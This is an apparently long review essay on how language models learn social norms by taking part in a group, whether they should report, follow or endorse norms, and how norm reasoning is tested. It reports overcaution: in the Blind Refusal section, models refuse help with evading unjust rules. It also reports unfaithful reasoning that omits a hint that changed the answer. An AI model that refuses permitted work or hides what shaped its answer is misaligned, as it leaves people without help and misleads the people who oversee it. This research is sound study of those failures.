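NormSage (Fung, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier system designed to discover norms from conversations in several languages and cultures. It observes from outside, so it cannot try leaving out the star to see what happens. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead joins a group and learns its norm partly by taking part.

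The newcomer in their experiment is Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters. It answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two background agents that run GPT-5 nano, know the group's norm and always follow it. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the background agents share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer watches at first and then takes part more and more.

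Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Thirty-eight are formatting instructions, such as including a lightning emoji, writing fewer than 30 words or beginning with "Great question!" The other ten use invented words, such as writing "velmish" in place of "a".

In the simplest version, the newcomer has only a record of its last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, and it rarely followed the norm even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model. The researchers then tried four designs for a norm-learning module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out.

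| Module | What it studies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Background agents' messages | Edits the draft to match their patterns |
| Infer + Edit | Background agents' messages | States the norm, then edits the draft to follow it |
| Contrastive | Background agents' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones | Looks for the rule that separates them, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Messages from both sides | Estimates what each agent believes the norm is, then edits |

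The modules made a large difference, but the results also depended heavily on which model they used. On average, the newcomer followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61.4 per cent. Infer + Edit ranged from 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 to 63.3 per cent with Gemma 4.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that learning a norm requires a component designed for it. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the modules' prompts also told them to look for a rule or a pattern. The newcomer with only a memory was told instead to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage. Its failure is good evidence that these models don't look for hidden norms unprompted, and doing so is part of normative competence. But adding a sentence about hidden rules to its prompt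 might have removed some of the difference in performance.

### Copying irrelevant habits

The researchers next gave the background agents habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the agents' habits included adding a star and using the words "side" and "velmish". The module concluded that every response must contain all four.

Typically, the better a module followed the norm, the more it also copied irrelevant habits, which the researchers call over-imitation. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules copied these habits somewhat less. But even when a module's description of the norm included the right rule, it often listed irrelevant habits too.

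Copying everything is a sensible way to get into the debate if there is room for it, because a message with all four features satisfies the norm whichever of them matters. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying everything harder by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. They told the newcomer and the module about the limit. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

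Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on children, who also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms. Preschoolers in a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a material loss, an adjustment the language models apparently didn't make.

The comparison is suggestive, but no children took part in the debates, and a child watching an adult open a box can see which steps do nothing. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the patterns in the background agents' messages, so it was following its prompt when it copied their habits. The results for Contrastive and Theory of Mind are better evidence of a real weakness, because they were instructed to find the simplest rule that explained the difference between the two sides' messages. If only one background agent used the star, the other's messages were enough to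 rule out the star.

### Whether text rules are a good substitute for social norms

Rules about symbols and invented words are well suited to testing norm learning because a model that follows them must have learned them from the group. They also resemble greetings and dress codes, which are just as arbitrary. But some of these rules test writing more than norm learning, since a model could understand that it must write an exact number of words or paragraphs and still miscount. The newcomer followed rules of that kind only 17.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for rules that required a small insertion, such as an emoji.

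Difficulty with norms does not easily explain some other results. When the rule was to begin messages with "gramblix", Direct Edit with Qwen3 did so 62.0 per cent of the time, but when the word was "zorbax", it did so only 1.6 per cent of the time. Some of the Contrastive module's failures may come from its editing prompt, which prohibited special characters even though about a third of the norms require a symbol or emoji.

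The rules also lack much of what makes a norm social. The background agents follow them because they are instructed to, not because each expects the other to, so the rules don't meet Bicchieri's definition. The rules have no purpose to infer, no exceptions and no differences between roles, and the sanction is always the same. The experiment tests only the first step of norm reasoning, which is connecting a sanction to the behaviour that caused it.

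It also used a very small newcomer, one set of questions and a group of only two. The results show serious failures in these systems but are weak evidence about the most capable current models.

### Stronger models and rules of movement

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on 50 arbitrary norms about movement. The model is a newcomer to a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where it moves around with five to nine other agents. The norm might reserve a door for people in shirts of a certain colour, or require a queue to form a zigzag. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on it. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks using what it has learned. The table shows how often each model completed its task without breaking the norm.

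| Newcomer | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 |
| People | 88.0 |

The models did much better here than chance or a program that took the shortest path and ignored the norm, which never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's score when told the norm shows that it mainly had trouble learning the norm rather than following it. The human figure overstates how well people typically did, because about four people tried each of 25 norms and the researchers counted only the best result for each.

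Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol over-imitates, by giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. They tested only the eight norms that the model had already followed perfectly. It still scored 100 per cent on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm.

The models' greater weakness was learning from others. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a red X, but revised this belief only after it was next sanctioned itself.

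In NormGym every breach gets a red X, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the belief that the move broke a norm, though on a real train a lack of reaction would be weak evidence. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own. A model that learns mainly from being sanctioned itself would have to offend people in every community it joined.

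Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Its success rate on norms it hadn't seen in training rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

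## Deciding when a norm should guide what the model says or does

Suppose a model has learned, by watching or asking, that employees of a firm never discuss their pay. Some employees think this norm prevents envy, while others think it helps the firm underpay people. The model could use what it knows in four ways.

| Act | Example | What it takes to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that the group holds the norm | "Most people at this firm think it's rude to ask what a colleague earns." | Evidence about the employees |
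| Advising someone who has to live with it | "If you want to ask Priya, do it in private and offer your own figure first." | Knowledge of the user's aims and of how others may react |
| Following it | In the firm's group chat, the model declines to guess who earns the most. | A reason for the norm to bind the model |
| Endorsing it | "You shouldn't ask colleagues what they earn." | A reason to think the norm is a good one |

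A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it might avoid discussing salaries in the group chat out of courtesy but, if someone asks for its view, say that openness would be fairer.

A model goes wrong when it slides from reporting a norm to telling someone to follow it. "Most people here think it's rude to ask about pay" easily becomes "It's rude to ask about pay", which no longer mentions whose opinion it is, and many readers will take that to mean "You shouldn't ask". A woman who suspects she earns less than the men on her team would then be told to keep quiet, when the model's only evidence is that her colleagues keep quiet.

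### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, the model that answered moral questions from the public, gave its answers in the shortened form. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million crowd workers' judgments, most of them from Social Chemistry 101. Users typed in a short description of an action, and Delphi replied with a phrase such as "it's rude".

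Delphi matched the crowd workers' judgments on 92.8 per cent of situations it hadn't seen in training. It often took account of context, judging it "rude" to ignore a friend's phone call but "ok" to ignore a call on a bus. It also made strange mistakes. Practising the drums was "okay" at 12:15 and "rude" at 12:30, and genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion "wasteful". The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. It added a disclaimer to the site within days, and soon required visitors to accept terms of use before asking anything.

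In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole project and would have done so even without these mistakes. They argued that Jiang and colleagues had collected people's opinions, averaged them and presented the result as ethical judgment. Averaging many people's guesses at the weight of an ox works well because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. They considered it a category error to treat morality the same way. They pointed out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and that a model trained on average opinion could repeat this prejudice as a moral verdict.

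*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the objection to any system that generates moral judgments. Communities revise their ethics through argument, and people can ask a crowd worker to defend an opinion, but nobody has to answer for a verdict that a model has assembled from thousands of opinions.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that one can report moral opinions without promoting them. The World Values Survey has collected people's moral views since 1981, and its researchers presumably don't mean to endorse what they find. Jiang and colleagues wanted people to interpret Delphi's answers the same way, and wrote that nobody should use the model for moral advice.

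This reply shows that a model could report opinions without endorsing them, but Delphi did not present its answers as reports. Jiang and colleagues give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive one. Delphi's answers had the prescriptive form. The World Values Survey also breaks its results down by country, whereas Delphi gave a single verdict without indicating whose view it was or how many people disagreed.

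A model that answered "about 70 per cent of American crowd workers would call this rude" would be predicting a moral judgment without making one, so Talat and colleagues go too far when they argue that generating a moral judgment is always normative. The answer could still strengthen the norm if readers conformed to it, but a published survey could have the same effect.

The two groups also disagree about averaging. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who believes in objective moral truths could compare moral opinions to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical guess. They take no position on this. Even if there are such truths, averaging only cancels out errors that differ from person to person, so it would not remove a prejudice that most people share.

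Delphi was even less like a survey when it guided another system. In one experiment, a language model proposed five next sentences for a story, and a program generally kept the one Delphi rated most acceptable. The system was following the crowd workers' norms, because those norms partly determined what it wrote.

Researchers tried to correct Delphi's biases in later versions. One of these, Delphi+, was also trained on new judgments of about 78,000 of the public's queries, many of them about gender, race and other identities. To test both models, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree in 1.3 per cent of cases and Delphi+ in 0.7 per cent. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi's figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of its original failures may therefore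 have described how the world treats these groups.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are clearer about whose opinions these are. They say that Delphi predicts the judgments of participants in the United States and that the crowd workers were mainly educated and white. They also introduce Delphi-Hybrid, which breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It then adds verdicts derived from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer with the fewest contradictions. This should make Delphi-Hybrid less likely to excuse genocide because genocide would create jobs. But its answers no longer simply predict what the crowd workers think, so someone has to justify the rules.

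### What could give a norm authority over a model

One possible reason to follow a norm is that the community practises it. This works well for a forum where every message opens with a greeting. The rule is arbitrary, following it takes almost no effort, and a newcomer who ignores it annoys people for no benefit. The case for letting models learn norms by taking part in a community is strongest for rules like this. But if most people in a town refuse to serve Roma, the same reasoning implies that a model taking bookings for a restaurant there should turn Roma customers away.

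In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. For example, a payroll assistant should keep each person's salary confidential because that is part of payroll work, even if employees tell one another what they earn. Roles also explain why a translator should convey an insult faithfully while a mediator might soften it.

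This view is less helpful when the role itself is unjust. In that town, people may expect anyone who takes bookings to turn Roma away. Negotiation would solve the problem only if Roma took part and had enough power to refuse bad terms. A general-purpose chatbot's role is also much less settled than a translator's, so fewer standards exist for it.

A model can use contractualism, the idea behind the MoralCoT prompt, without an actual negotiation. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2025) propose resource-rational contractualism, in which a model approximates the agreement that the people affected would reach, with as much effort as the case deserves. It could apply an existing rule to a routine phone call, but consider each person's interests separately when the stakes are high or the rule doesn't fit. In the firm, employees might well agree that anyone may ask about pay and anyone may decline to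 answer. That would help people who suspect they are underpaid without forcing anyone to reveal a salary.

A contractualist model would have difficulty judging a norm whose victims can't agree to anything, such as a custom of slaughtering animals painfully. It would also have little basis for a judgment when people's convictions are so opposed that no terms would be acceptable to all.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue for using law as a guide. In a democracy, laws ideally come from public procedures that citizens can hold to account, whereas private companies write most of the principles that now guide AI systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a model could obey the laws that would apply to a person in its place. A model marketing a product would then make no fraudulent claims, even in a trade where everybody exaggerates. Law also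 settles part of the dispute about pay, since US federal law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay.

However, it can be hard to tell which country's law applies. An employee may live in one country and use a model that a company in a second country runs on servers in a third. Most everyday etiquette has no law behind it, and an argument based on democratic procedure gives no reason to obey a dictator's censorship law. A good law can also fit a case badly. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions running a red light in an emergency, which people might excuse. Kolt and colleagues describe law as a lower bound that other approaches should complement.

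Moral principles can give a model grounds to reject a norm even when it is both customary and legal. Slavery was once both in parts of the United States, but it violates the principle that all people have equal dignity. Principles are less useful when they conflict. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where one norm forbids lying and another forbids hurting people one loves.

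A model guided by principles can also condemn too much. If it applied a principle of equality strictly, it might denounce separate seating for men and women at a religious service, even if the women there value it. Developers also have to choose the principles, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues started from many people's judgments instead.

The justification a model needs depends on whether it is reporting, following or endorsing a norm. Reporting a norm accurately requires only evidence. A community's practice is usually a good enough reason to follow a harmless norm, within the limits of the model's role. If the norm burdens someone, the model also needs reason to think that this person would accept it, and law or basic moral principles may still rule out following it. Endorsing a norm requires a moral argument, because neither custom nor law shows that a norm is good.

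### When users, audiences and developers disagree

Suppose a manager from an office where people criticise one another bluntly wants a model to write an equally blunt email to someone in an office where people expect tact. The company that supplies the model has instructed it never to criticise staff in writing.

The reader's norms are good evidence of how the reader will take the email, so the model should mention them to the manager. But the manager may have a reason to be blunt, and the email will go out in the manager's name. The model should therefore still help if the manager wants to keep the email blunt, unless it would seriously wrong the reader, for example by humiliating them in front of colleagues.

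The model can follow the company's instruction without endorsing it, by telling the manager that it can't write criticism of staff here. It should not say that criticism is unkind, because that would present a company policy as a moral judgment.

Kolt and colleagues observe that most current methods train models to follow company policies or satisfy individual users' preferences. These methods don't directly represent the person who receives the email, so a model may need separate training to consider the audience.

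A company's instructions deserve less weight when they work against the user. The firm where nobody discusses pay might tell its chatbot to discourage employees from comparing salaries. The chatbot could decline to discuss the subject, but if it told an American employee that comparing salaries is forbidden, that statement would usually be false.

### Norms that members privately reject

Suppose that 80 per cent of the firm's employees would happily compare salaries, but most believe their colleagues would take offence. This is a case of pluralistic ignorance, and an accurate report would include both the norm against discussing pay and the employees' private opinions. "People here don't want to discuss pay" would be false, even though it would lead to correct predictions about their behaviour.

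A model advising an employee should still warn that a direct question may cause awkwardness, since colleagues don't yet know that most of them agree. It could suggest an anonymous poll. The model itself has less reason to follow this norm than one that people actually support, but still has some, because a fifth of the employees want privacy and may have good reasons for it.

The model should also be careful about revealing who disagrees with a norm. Naming people who privately reject a norm might at worst cause embarrassment at this firm, but it could put them in danger in a community that punishes dissent.

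### Whether models recognise rules that don't deserve compliance

Some rules don't deserve compliance at all, and Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models treat them differently from fair ones. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, made by authorities ranging from governments to landlords and families. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the model should have refused. In the others, there was a good reason not to comply:

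- the authority had no right to make the rule;
- the rule itself was unjust or pointless;
- someone was applying it unfairly;
- the user had a compelling reason to break it.

In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

The researchers collected answers from 18 configurations of models and had GPT-5.4 classify them. The models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defective rules or justified exceptions, and with 4.2 per cent of the control requests. They therefore distinguished the two to some extent, but usually withheld help even when the researchers thought the rule did not deserve compliance. Dangerous content explains only part of this, because the models still withheld help 59.6 per cent of the time when helping required no hazardous knowledge.

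The GPT-5.4 models helped least, with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of these requests. Grok 4 helped most, with 58.0 per cent, but it also helped with 33.5 per cent of the control requests, which involved fair rules. The difference between its two figures, 24.5 percentage points, is slightly larger than the average difference of about 20, so Pattison and colleagues go too far in concluding that Grok 4 does not distinguish just rules from unjust ones. However, it helped people evade fair rules too often to be a good alternative to the GPT-5.4 models.

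The three-quarters figure also includes some useful answers. GPT-5.4 counted an answer as help only if the user could act on it to get round the rule, so a sympathetic answer that explained how to appeal counted as a refusal. For a tenant who would lose her home if the landlord caught her breaking a rule, the best advice might be to appeal. Pattison and colleagues are right, though, that such answers don't give users what they asked for. They also worry that people will ask chatbots about unjust rules instead of asking in public forums, so less of this practical knowledge will be available to others.

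Only some of the refusals were "blind". GPT-5.4 classified 56.5 per cent of them as cases where the model had considered whether the rule deserved compliance. By this count, models withheld help without considering the question in about a third of all answers to these requests. The true share is probably higher, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often classified models as having considered it.

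*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar's essay for the Cosmos Institute, distinguishes the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them. Many of the refusals fit this distinction, since the models discussed what was wrong with the rule but still withheld help. Lazar suggests that training models to obey their own rules has made them too eager to enforce other rules on users. The experiment can't test this explanation, because it compared finished models without varying how developers had trained them.

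While preparing the study, Lazar wanted to find forum posts by people seeking ways around unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex refused to help, but Claude explained its objections and dropped them once Lazar had addressed them. This is only one anecdote, but it shows an alternative to enforcing every rule or helping people evade any of them. The model can ask what is wrong with the rule and take the answer into account.

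The experiment provides little evidence about unwritten social norms, because most of its cases involve explicit rules and all were meant to be clear-cut. The norm against discussing pay would probably have failed the checks, since a reasonable person could defend it as protecting privacy. No one has yet measured how models treat contested norms like this one.

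## Testing whether a model reasons about norms

Most published tests cannot show whether a model reasons about norms or only predicts verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested language models' moral competence. The table shows what the papers did.

| What the papers did | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored verdicts | 68 | 99 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96 |
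| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48 |
| Tested whether a model can be steered between moral outlooks | 13 | 19 |
| Scored whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15 |
| Tested whether a model knows when to ask for more information | 3 | 4 |

None of the papers tested whether a model's justification had anything to do with how it reached its verdict.

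Snoswell and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers test models. Researchers should use unfiltered material, such as long recordings, instead of tidy scenarios. They should score the quality of the reasoning and how well a model can be steered, instead of the accuracy of its verdicts. They should also check whether the model is reasonable and consistent, instead of comparing its verdicts with a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues call a model reasonable if it gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes.

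Somebody has to decide where the range of acceptable answers ends, which is difficult. Suppose Tom, whose mother is in hospital, asks what to do if the hospital rings while he is in the quiet carriage. It is reasonable to answer and walk to the end of the carriage, or to let it ring and call back from there, but not to ignore the hospital until tomorrow. People will disagree about whispering at his seat, so a strict scorer would penalise an answer that many passengers would defend, while a lenient one might accept almost anything.

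Snoswell and colleagues reject reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. This objection is weaker against a test of social norms, because researchers can find out what a group expects. For example, they can ask the regular passengers whether they expect quiet. A test can therefore use reference answers for what a group expects, and judge the advice a model gives and the norms it endorses by whether they are reasonable.

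### How a high average hides a failure

Suppose a test asks whether 100 behaviours are acceptable in each of two communities, and the communities disagree about 20 of them. One model always answers correctly for the first community, but gives the same answers for the second. It gets both verdicts right for the 80 behaviours the communities agree on, and one of the two right for each of the other 20. It therefore scores 160 + 20 = 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent, without getting both verdicts right for any behaviour the communities disagree about.

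In general, if the communities disagree about a share *d* of the behaviours, this model scores 1 − *d*/2. If they disagree about only 5 behaviours in 100, it scores 97.5 per cent. A model that cannot tell the communities apart therefore scores higher the more alike they are.

The table compares it with two other hypothetical models. One takes account of the community but gets a random 10 per cent of its verdicts wrong. The other assumes that the communities always disagree and guesses which one accepts the behaviour. The figures for these two are averages.

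| Model | Verdicts right (of 200) | Contrasting pairs fully right (of 20) | Shared pairs fully right (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the community | 180 | 0 | 80 |
| Makes random errors | 180 | 16 | 65 |
| Assumes constant disagreement | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The first two models have the same overall score, but the contrasting pairs show that the first model cannot tell the communities apart. A test should therefore count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, and report contrasting pairs separately. The test also needs shared pairs, because the third model gets half the contrasting pairs right by guessing.

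Twenty contrasting pairs are too few for a precise result. If a model gets 80 per cent of them right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 200 pairs. Since most everyday norms are similar across societies, researchers will have to look for contrasts deliberately. A survey of a single country, like the American one that Strimling and colleagues used, contains no contrasts between societies.

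### A test plan

The same principle, changing one thing and checking what else changes, can be used to test the other parts of norm reasoning.

| Test | Example | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change one relevant fact | The caller is a friend, then a hospital | Recognising defeaters |
| Change only the community | The same call, on a train where passengers accept short calls | Knowing whose norm applies |
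| Invent a norm | Ferry passengers turn their empty cups upside down so that the crew can see which to collect | Drawing conclusions from a rule and its purpose |
| Alter the norm midway | From noon, an upturned cup means "no refill, thanks" | Updating |
| Leave the facts unhighlighted | A transcript of a whole journey, with the call somewhere in the middle | Noticing what matters |
| Compare conduct with stated judgment | The model says private messages should stay private, then handles someone's inbox | Acting on the norm |

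Each test should require the model to give a verdict, state the rule, identify whom it binds and predict who would react to a breach. The last requirement matters because results on NormReact show that models can predict far more punishment than people do.

One test gives the model pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. Some of these changes should be irrelevant, such as the colour of the phone in a scenario about a phone call. A third version can leave out who was calling, to see whether the model asks.

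*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant changes to a case affect which features models list as morally relevant. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each of 1,000 short cases, then did so again after the researchers added trivial details, an unrelated story or an old chat. A program scored how close the two lists were in meaning, with 1 for identical lists. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

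This is good evidence that noise does not completely disrupt current models, but the score could stay high even if a model lost one decisive fact. If seven of eight features had a match at 0.9 and the best match for the hospital was 0.6, the average would still be 0.86. The researchers also point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. To detect such a model, a test would have to include a change that should alter the answer.

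Researchers also need to know how often a model's verdict changes when the facts of the case stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and collected verdicts from four models. Trivial edits flipped 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, but the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of posts even without edits, so the edits may have had little effect. Retelling the story from a neutral first- or third-person viewpoint flipped 24.3 per cent. Some of those flips may be legitimate, because the retelling also removed the forum's vocabulary, which is a clue to whose norms apply.

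**Inventing and altering norms.** A model cannot have memorised the verdicts for a norm that someone made up last week. The rule about ferry cups also has a purpose to reason from, unlike the hidden rules in *Reading the Room*. A model that understands it should say that a passenger who is still drinking may leave the cup upright, and that the rule doesn't apply to a flask from home. After the rule changes at noon, the model should read upturned cups differently, but still judge what someone did at eleven by the old rule.

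**Leaving the relevant facts unmarked.** Test scenarios usually point the model to the relevant facts. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, chooses a loaded word like "steal" and ends with a question about right and wrong. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with members of the public, and had other people judge the answers. On 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the public. On 12 new ones, with loaded words removed and irrelevant details added, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered.

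The new scenarios were more detailed than the published ones, which the models could also have seen in training, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the extra detail. The later test on 1,000 cases changed each case only by adding noise. Its results were much better, but it used newer models and measured stability instead of quality. Neither study used anything as messy as a recording of a real train journey.

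**Comparing conduct with judgment.** In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas. A grading model classified the answers using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. It placed 86 per cent in the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles. About 20 per cent of people reason that way. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave principled reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

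That mismatch is weak evidence of inconsistency. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and the same choice can follow from reasons at several stages. The models' choices were also hypothetical. A stronger test would be to ask a model whether it is acceptable to forward a colleague's private message, then, in a separate session, give it an office task that it could finish faster by forwarding one.

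Researchers should report the six results separately, because an average would hide a failure on one test, just as the 90 per cent score did. They should also give the same questions to people from the communities concerned. For the invented norms, they can compare the model with people who have just read the rule. If the model does about as well as these people on every test, that would be good evidence that it reasons about norms.

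### Grading the reasoning with MoReBench

A program can score pairs of verdicts, but grading an explanation requires a list of what a good one contains. *MoReBench* (2025) provides such lists for 1,000 moral dilemmas, using 23,018 criteria from 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes and a negative one by not doing it. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria as a percentage of the total weight, ignoring minus signs.

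A short list for Tom's phone call might look like this:

- considers that the call may be about his mother's operation (+3);
- considers the woman asleep opposite (+2);
- suggests that he leave his seat to talk (+2);
- tells him to ignore the hospital (−3).

An answer that mentions the operation and says Tom should leave his seat, but omits the sleeping woman, meets criteria worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 out of 10 points and scores 80.

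The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas. They graded each model's final answer and its reasoning trace, the text a model produces before answering. For some commercial models, they had only a summary of the trace. The table shows the average share of criteria satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Reasoning trace (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7 | 68.9 |
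| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 72.1 |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| Giving useful guidance | 50.1 | 73.0 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 85.1 |

*MoReBench*, a summary by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) for the company Scale AI, concludes that models have learned to avoid harm without learning to weigh competing considerations. In one dilemma, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but cutting its help might hurt them in a coming tournament. GPT-5-mini weighed independent thinking against the value of the help, while Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the harm to learning in its reasoning trace and then stopped considering it.

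The low score for weighing considerations is informative, but its contrast with the score for avoiding harm is less so, because a model can avoid harmful advice by saying very little. An empty response would satisfy every negative criterion.

The results also depend heavily on which text the researchers graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest of all 14 models, but 74.3 on its final answers, slightly above GPT-5. Its traces may have scored badly because they were summaries. A length-corrected version multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. For traces, this lowers GPT-5's score from 61.3 to 15.7. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote much less, so its score falls only from 50.9 to 40.0, which puts it ahead of GPT-5. The correction discourages padding, but it also penalises a model for covering more of what matters.

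Scores on the traces barely correlated with scores in mathematics or coding, which Handoko and colleagues take as a sign that moral reasoning is a distinct ability. This conclusion is tentative because the study covered only 14 models and the results depend so much on the choice of text.

MoReBench's most useful feature for testing norms is that it can reward good reasoning towards different conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite actions, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). A version for social norms would need different experts, because 83 per cent of those who wrote the criteria came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and may not know what passengers in Egypt expect.

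### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer, which even an excellent explanation may not do.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer is to add a hint to a question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with hints, such as a user's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

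A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, though the answers may omit it just because they are shorter. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn of the influence. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 points apart. The questions were also academic, so the rates for social norms could differ. In the carriage example, the equivalent failure would be for a model to excuse a phone call because the user seems to want it excused, and then explain that short calls are generally considerate.

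MoReBench found more encouraging evidence by replacing models' reasoning traces with arguments written by experts. Three models changed their choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time when the new argument supported the opposite action, and less than 10 per cent of the time when it supported the action they had already chosen. MoReBench concludes that traces are probably faithful in this setting. The experiment shows that the content of a trace affects the choice, but it can't show that a model's own trace includes everything that influenced the choice, because a user's opinion could steer the trace towards a conclusion without appearing in it.

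Two other methods test the explanation directly. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes one for cases where a model's stated reason is that an option lacks something. The experimenter supplies the missing fact and checks whether the decision changes. For example, if a model explains that a phone call was rude because nothing suggests it was urgent, the experimenter can add that a hospital was calling. A program can score the result without judging the explanation. An unchanged verdict would show that the stated reason was not decisive, though it could still have been one of several reasons.

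The other method is to check whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a different case. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this as a training goal. In one example, the trained model first reasons towards "yes", then states that it is deferring to the user's opinion and answers "no". A reader can correctly predict that it would have said "yes" if the user had expressed no opinion. For norms, researchers could show people a model's explanation of its verdict on one phone call and ask them to predict its verdicts on ten others.

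Researchers can also question a model's explanation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges individual steps in a model's argument, on the theory that a model only imitating moral reasoning should fail to defend them. This would catch a crude imitation, but a model trained on many arguments may also have learned how people defend them.

### Contamination and the format of the question

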